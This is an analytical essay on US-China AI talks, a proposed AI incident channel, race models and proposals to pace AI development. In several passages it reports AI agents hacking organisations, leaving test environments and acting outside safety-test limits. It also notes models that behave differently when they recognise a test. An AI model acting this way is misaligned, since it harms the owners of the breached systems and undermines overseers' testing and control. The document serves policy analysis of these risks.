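Researchers can describe what they saw in another country, but only governments can make commitments for their states or officially warn each other in an emergency. Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials moved from a single inconclusive meeting about AI to a standing dialogue and a planned channel for reporting serious AI accidents. They have not agreed on any limit to the speed of AI development.

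### The official record

The two governments first held talks about AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round. The American side said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement covered the decision in which a software error could kill the most people, but it required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022.

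AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The leaders also discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. Both governments claimed to have achieved stability, by which Washington meant a package of practical deals and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship (Liu, 2026, *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*).

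On September 20, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

The White House summit later that week produced the clearest commitments so far. Both governments published nearly the same text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz,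 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI. The difference in name hardly matters, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what the other accepted.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

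In that interview, described in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave two versions of the commitment. In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets as long as a person had approved the operation. Bessent's remarks alone don't settle which version Xi accepted.

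| Meeting | Written commitment by both governments | One side's account only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability" in general, but no formal AI dialogue | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals (Bessent) |
| New York, September 2026 | None | A proposed notification system (Bessent) |
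| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Agreement on the name "super intelligence" (White House) |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None reported on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) |

### A warning system for AI accidents

The incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Such accidents have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three other organizations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the limits of safety tests.

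Australia is an American ally. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether OpenAI had lost control of its software or whether American spies were using the company as cover.

The two governments have said little in public about how the channel will work. Bessent first spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, then in November referred to "serious incidents." Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

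In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed filling some of these gaps by having the governments name the departments responsible, specify which incidents require a notice, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher who testified to Congress, favors starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before anyone negotiates detailed duties to disclose. Selective sharing would be easier to begin, but it would let each government withhold whatever embarrassed it most, whereas withholding a listed incident under Sun's proposal would break a rule.

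A notice about an American model would have to start with the company. OpenAI, for example, would have to discover that its agent had left the test environment and report this to the US government, which would decide whether to tell China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies the lack of a role for private companies as a gap in the plan. This gap is serious because the companies hold the records and can switch the model off.

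A useful notice could be short. It would name the affected systems, say whether the agent was still running, and list the network addresses it was using so that the other side could block it. It wouldn't have to explain how the agent had escaped or which software flaw it had exploited.

Even so, a government might prefer to say nothing. Sending a notice means admitting that one of its companies broke into foreign computers, which invites lawsuits and demands for compensation. The notice may also reveal a weakness at the company that other intruders could use. If the government's own spies are in the same foreign network, a notice could lead investigators to them.

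The government receiving a notice may also doubt it, because a real attacker would have good reason to call an attack an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be either. If Washington would send a notice after 90 percent of accidents, but would also send a false one after 30 percent of attacks, then a notice raises the chance of an accident to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

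An attacker would be much less likely to warn Beijing before it had found the intruder, and with enough detail to shut the intruder down. If only 5 percent of attackers would send such a warning, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to about 95 percent once Beijing receives one.

The channel could also make silence more dangerous. With the first set of numbers, if no notice arrives, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an accident falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, because it expects that Washington would have reported an accident. But the company may not have noticed yet, as happened to Anthropic with its July break-ins. The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise with any channel that people expected to work. Letting either government use the channel to ask about an intrusion would help, because Beijing wouldn't have to guess what the silence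 meant.

### How earlier hotlines worked

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link for written messages. The two governments set it up in 1963, after a message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form during the Cuban missile crisis.

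The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a serious crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson ordered aircraft from a carrier to the scene. Moscow might have thought that the United States was entering the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate.

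The message gave the Soviet Union no military advantage, and the arms race went on as before. Moscow could also check the claim by watching what the planes did. An AI agent's actions inside a computer network are harder to see, so a notice about AI would need technical details that the other side could test for itself.

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

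A better connection won't help if Beijing refuses to talk to show anger. Having technical staff handle AI notices might help, since they could exchange facts even when their leaders weren't speaking. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

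### Unofficial talks

Unofficial talks let people try out ideas that no government has approved. The best-known series on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. Its participants include Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines," including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with keeping advanced AI under human control.

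The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Sun's center at Tsinghua have run a separate series of talks on AI and national security since 2019. These talks include former officials and deal more with military uses. The two institutions have produced a shared glossary of AI terms. It could help with the incident channel, where a notice has to make clear in both languages whether a model escaped its controls, malfunctioned or followed a criminal's instructions.

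The scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting in 2024, and two years later the two governments agreed on a channel for it. The idea may have reached official policy through these meetings, but the order of events does not prove it. Bessent presented the channel as an American proposal, and it came after a summer in which AI agents had hacked several organizations. Hotlines are also an old idea that officials could have thought of without the scientists.

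The need for government approval limits unofficial talks in China but not in the United States. Chan said at the Brookings event in October that official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. Chinese experts who need permission to travel are unlikely to discuss sensitive subjects without that approval. Official talks may therefore make unofficial ones more useful, even when the officials themselves achieve little.

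### The Security Council and China's new organization

Two American AI executives took their own proposals to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington. As Roytburg reports, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps:

- agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- systems for governments to verify each other's commitments
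- a global alert system.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He added that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If that is true, competition does not always force the company to move at full speed, although OpenAI could end a voluntary slowdown whenever it chose.

Amodei's plan goes much further than the channel Bessent had proposed three days earlier. It would limit what countries do with AI and check that they comply, while Bessent's channel would only be used to report what had gone wrong. But Amodei's first step, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, would not necessarily slow developers either, because it restricts one use of a model and leaves companies free to make the next model stronger.

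Other speakers worried about who would benefit from safety rules. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology," which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said that control of powerful AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than the technology itself. Roytburg points out that rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. This is a much better reason for governments to help pay for the tests than for leaving dangerous models untested.

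The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. On September 23, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next morning, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said AI must always stay under human control.

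Roytburg observes that Xi's words closely matched those of speakers at the Council. But China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so Xi was repeating existing Chinese policy. The phrase is also vague enough for nearly everyone to accept, since a company can say its AI is under human control without slowing its releases.

China would rather discuss such rules in bodies where developing countries have more influence. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later, with Pakistan among the founding members. It mainly offers AI access to countries that fear depending on a few American companies. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China's international AI cooperation was also open to developed countries.

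The organization could spread basic safety practices to countries that have no AI institute of their own. It is less suited to easing American fears because its founders include no major Western democracy. Some Chinese commentators treat it as a victory over Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared that China's partnerships with 28 other countries were giving Beijing the upper hand.

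In May, Bessent gave the opposite explanation, that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Each side thus attributes the other's willingness to talk to weakness. Officials who believe this have a reason to press their advantage, even while they negotiate.

### What talks can change

Talks can make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict without slowing anyone down, since even a government racing as hard as it can doesn't want to fight a war over a software error. Bessent defended the Shenzhen agreement on these grounds, saying that human involvement in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. Sun argues similarly that the incident channel requires the two governments to recognize shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

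For the same reason, such agreements do little to reduce competitive pressure. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the US and Chinese governments can keep talking while they compete, though the talks have not made either of them compete less. On September 8, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless, but the New York talks went ahead twelve days later. In November, the US tightened its chip rules shortly before the Shenzhen summit, which also went ahead.

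Talks could slow development if they changed what officials believe about the danger. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants technical experts from the two countries to discuss how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build test environments that can contain them. If such work convinced both governments that they could not control a superintelligence, their preferences would move toward those of a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

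That is a long way off. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the October meeting at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Bessent's plan for the dialogue is similarly modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That could ease the pressure a little if it leads both governments to require the same tests.

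### The case against talking

Some critics think that talks could do harm, and Semafor reports that the disagreement does not follow party lines. One fear is that China will use talks to catch up. But talks give China extra time only if the United States slows down during them, and Washington has kept its chip controls in place throughout. The objection is stronger against a negotiated pause, because if American companies stopped work and Chinese companies secretly continued, an American lead of three or four months could soon disappear.

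Another fear is that Washington will give up chip controls in return for promises about safety. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Such a trade is easier because the same officials, Bessent and He, also negotiate over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths. The return of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 shows that the Trump administration will bargain with chips. So far, though, it does not appear to have traded them for AI safety. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line."

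It would be safer to give the incident channel its own staff and rules, so that neither side could suspend it during a trade dispute or demand concessions for answering. A channel that depended on good relations would probably fail when the two countries most needed it. The German Marshall Fund's article, which supports modest talks, concedes that recent engagement with China has produced little but frustration.

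Critics also worry that talks will expose American weaknesses. An official who explains how a model escaped its test environment may show a rival how to attack the lab. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, replies in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the United States also learns from talks. She says that conversations with Chinese officials show where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it has succeeded or failed.

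Chu's point is strong for Americans who don't trust China, because it holds even if Beijing never keeps a promise. It is less helpful for building trust. Chu also said that talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, which gives Chinese officials good reason to send delegates who know little about the leading labs. Both sides can more easily accept accident notices, because a government can use one to tell the other which computers to protect without revealing much about how the model works.

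## Knowing what the rival can do

Open releases, lab visits and detailed technical talks reveal much more about a lab's capabilities than an accident notice does. Their effect on tension depends on what the other side learns. American officials might relax if they learned that Chinese labs were further behind than feared. Kimi K3's launch had the opposite effect because it made the American lead look smaller than officials had thought.

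Several mathematical models examine when knowing more about a rival makes a race safer. Some are about knowing how capable the rival is, and others are about knowing whether it has slowed down.

### When a close rival makes a team less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

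A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would want to change alone. For two teams, these levels depend on what they know:

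- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team wins with *s* = (the gap between them)/*e*.

In each case, safety is capped at 1. Suppose that *μ* is 1.5, enmity is 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, the winner's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety equals the gap between them, 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

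The stronger team can't keep its safety at 0.6 once the weaker one knows how close it is. The weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. That would give it almost a 40 percent chance of success, while it gets nothing if the other team wins. The stronger team expects this and cuts its safety to 0.2. It can stop there because the weaker team would have to give up all precautions to win.

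Public knowledge has the opposite effect when the gap is wide. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be only 10 percent. The table averages over all possible capabilities of the two teams, with *μ* still at 1.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
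| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Making capabilities public is slightly worse on average than keeping them private when enmity is high, and slightly better when it is lower. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, which would also reveal what each team can do. In this example, an exchange program that revealed both teams' capabilities and halved enmity would cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 30 percent, but one that didn't reduce enmity would do slight harm.

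### When luck also matters

In that model, the more capable team always wins, so even a small gap in capability decides the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter determines how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning.

If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent at a decisiveness of 2, and to 88 percent at a decisiveness of 20. States therefore have much less reason to cut corners when decisiveness is low, even if they know they are close.

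In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering wide gaps outweighs the harm from discovering narrow ones. Risk also rises if the eventual loser can cause a disaster during the race, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. AI is closer to this case, since both American and Chinese labs test dangerous systems.

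Historical examples suggest that learning what a rival can do can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviets had four such missiles, compared with 40 American ones. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But when the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed a close race in space in October 1957, President Eisenhower sped up the American program. These cases are only illustrations, and the missile case is better evidence of how many missiles a frightened government builds than of how carefully it builds them.

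A country that learns it is far behind may not calm down either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology until it catches up. But in the race experiment described earlier, people who fell behind were more inclined to take risks.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Physicists published major results on nuclear fission at first, but American scientists began concealing theirs around 1940, as a bomb began to seem achievable. If AI follows this pattern, revealing capabilities is more likely to help early in the race than near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experts still thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster since then, so their warning about the late stage matters more now.

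### Two firms that watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's actions and can change speed, pause or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger unless a firm's capability gets ahead of safety, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

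Each firm earns continuously instead of competing for a final prize. It earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Racing means that both firms develop at top speed, and pacing means that they develop only as fast as safety research advances. Either is stable if neither firm could gain by doing something else.

Suppose that a month at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1 percent, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 1 percent a month, and pacing together by 0.5 percent, so the joint race is worth an extra 0.5 percent a month. A firm that races instead of pacing against a rival already at top speed gains an extra 1 percent. What happens depends on how the monthly risk of disaster from racing compares with these two numbers:

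- **Below 0.5 percent**, only racing is stable, because its extra profits are worth more than the danger.
- **Between 0.5 and 1 percent**, both are stable. The firms would be better off pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.
- **Above 1 percent**, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, the leader gains by slowing down for a while.

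In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, *α* is a firm's gain from its own progress, and *β* is its loss from its rival's progress. If the risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.

The middle case resembles a stag hunt, so talks could help by persuading each side to expect restraint from the other. But the firms also need to start close to the safety line. If capability is already far beyond it, the leader loses so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing.

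### When the news comes late

A lab can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed. If its rival finds out six months later, the cheater is ahead by three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it can't close the gap because both are now moving equally fast.

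Pacing fails if the danger is too low to make it attractive, no matter how quickly each side learns what its rival can do. If the danger is above a higher cutoff, pacing can last however long that information is delayed. If the danger is between these two levels and never rises above the higher one, pacing can last only if the delay stays within a certain limit.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside the labs and report on unreleased models. This would leave a cheater less time to build a secret lead.

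However, faster news does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival might be the kind that never stops. With somewhat faster news, a firm is tempted to wait to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The danger is so great that they can still agree to stop together if each would need more than about 2.3 periods to see that the other had stopped (the length of a period is arbitrary). If the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that the agreement fails, and both race until disaster. If it is below 0.6, one firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon see this and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring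 could therefore make matters worse when trust is low.

### What the different answers assume

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety only once. A team that learns a rival is close knows how far to cut its precautions, and no team can respond later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, seeing what the rival does makes restraint possible, because a firm can slow down, check whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume a single choice, but they acknowledge that information could play a different role where states can make agreements.

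The rewards also differ. With an enmity of 1, a losing team has nothing left to protect, so even a small chance of success justifies a large risk of disaster. By contrast, a firm with continuing profits has something to lose even when it is behind.

Commercial competition looks more like the second case, since a company can lose one round, keep many of its customers and try again. A race for an AI that gave its owner permanent dominance would look more like the first. Officials who believe AI can give that kind of dominance will probably hurry when they learn that a rival is close, whether or not that belief is true.

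Open releases mostly show how capable a rival's current model is, but restraint depends much more on knowing how fast the rival is developing the next one. Americans could learn from Kimi K3's weights how capable Moonshot's model was, but not whether the company was training its successor at full speed.

### How long a pause can hold

To verify a limit on development, inspectors would have to count chips, audit data centers and check that large training runs happen only at sites they can monitor. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China do this during a pause from 2035 to 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long such an agreement could last before cheating became too tempting.

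As in the earlier leader-and-follower example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has those 12 months to discover this and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. The time to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved.

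Gan values a joint pause at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time at 3.2. Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* per month, so they find it within *w* months with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is now the number 2.718. A country that they catch in time gets only the value of an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if *m* is at least *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* (xi) measures how tempting it is:

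*ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. The agreement can hold in month *d* only if

*T*(*d*) ≥ *ℓ* + *ξ*/*m*ₘₐₓ

where *T*(*d*) is the time the follower would need to catch up, *ℓ* is the time the leader needs to respond after a discovery, and *m*ₘₐₓ is the most monitoring that both countries will pay for. If the leader can respond at once, the right-hand side is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level in month 18.9, and the agreement can't hold after that.

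| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

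The values and costs are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing that an agreement can weaken while the visible gap stays the same. Plan A's five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring or other help to last. A treaty that also froze each side's computing power would prevent this weakening in the model, but it would be harder to negotiate.

The United States and China are also more evenly matched than the leader and follower in the example. The American lead in broad capability is probably three or four months, not six. Chinese companies have about a seventh of American computing power, while the follower's own research is equivalent to using only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Both differences probably shorten the time available to respond.

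Inspectors can deter cheating without being able to reliably stop it. In this example, a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. The costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn.

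The leader also has to be willing to race again if it catches the follower breaking the agreement. If it thinks a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, it would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows this. With that scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, there has been too little safety research to make the threat to race again believable.

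### Whether a release shows restraint

Governments can also try to reassure each other without inspections, by accepting costs that a hostile government would refuse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is restraint in using AI rather than in building it, but a promise to slow down raises many of the same problems. They consider four kinds of cost:

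- **Tying hands:** the government pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation after a public pledge.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Installment costs:** it has to keep paying in future, whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays now but recovers the money if it keeps its promise, for example by placing assets in escrow.

Sunk and installment costs don't work well, because a government that planned to dominate others would accept them too. It would gain even more than a peaceful government from avoiding an attack while it was still building its AI. Tying hands works only if breaking the promise would hurt a country more than dominance would benefit it, and a country powerful enough to dominate the rest may not care much about its reputation. Escrow is more promising in principle, but the assets would have to be enormous. Even a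 sincere promise might not survive a change of leaders. Private diplomatic assurances are weaker still, because a government gives up almost nothing by making them.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some sales and can't take the model back, but it can still race with its next one. Moonshot may even make money from open releases because they bring in customers, so a company that intended to race would make them too. OpenAI or Anthropic would give up far more income by releasing its best model. That would be stronger evidence that the company was willing to sacrifice profit, but not that it would slow down.

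A developer gives up even less by releasing a model if it keeps a stronger one private, as MiniMax did with the full version of M4. If Moonshot had a private model six months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, it would lose some sales by releasing K3.1 Pro but keep its six-month lead.

A release can prove that a developer is capable of building the released model, but not that it has nothing better. A release can therefore convince a rival that the race is closer than it thought, but not that the race is less close. Governments may also read a company's release as a sign of what its country can do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

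Proving that no stronger model exists might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centers. A more modest check would let an outside evaluator examine one company's unreleased models and computing records to confirm that its published model is its best. American companies would accept this more readily from METR than from Chinese inspectors, but the Chinese government would have less reason to believe METR's findings.

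## A protected lead or a joint laboratory

A country that is far enough ahead has less need to know what its rival is doing, because even a successful secret program would take a long time to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to widen its lead and use part of it for safety work. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have instead proposed that the United States and China run a laboratory together, so that neither gets powerful AI before the other. Both proposals respond to the fear that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate everyone else.

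### The case for a lead

Amodei argued for chip controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

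DeepSeek's cheap models did not change Amodei's mind. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of reaching 40 percent to $5 million. But companies go on spending $10 million or more and get a better model, so a country with far more chips can still train the best one.

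Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, turned this into a target of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028. The company wants Washington to tighten chip controls, stop unauthorized distillation and promote American AI abroad. It argues that companies in a close race will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

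In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
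- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

More than 1,100 AI company staff had already asked for something similar in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026. It urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei linked to the letter and borrowed its title, but according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

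*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed on November 30. In it, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable." *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backed three bills to tighten chip controls.

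Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had welcomed the September essay, but the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting Amodei decide how fast the industry should go, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

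This criticism is partly right, because a rule that slows every lab equally keeps them in the same order, which benefits whichever company is in front. But that is a reason for the government to set the pace instead of Anthropic, which a law would accomplish. It has no bearing on whether the current pace is safe.

### Whether chip controls widen the gap

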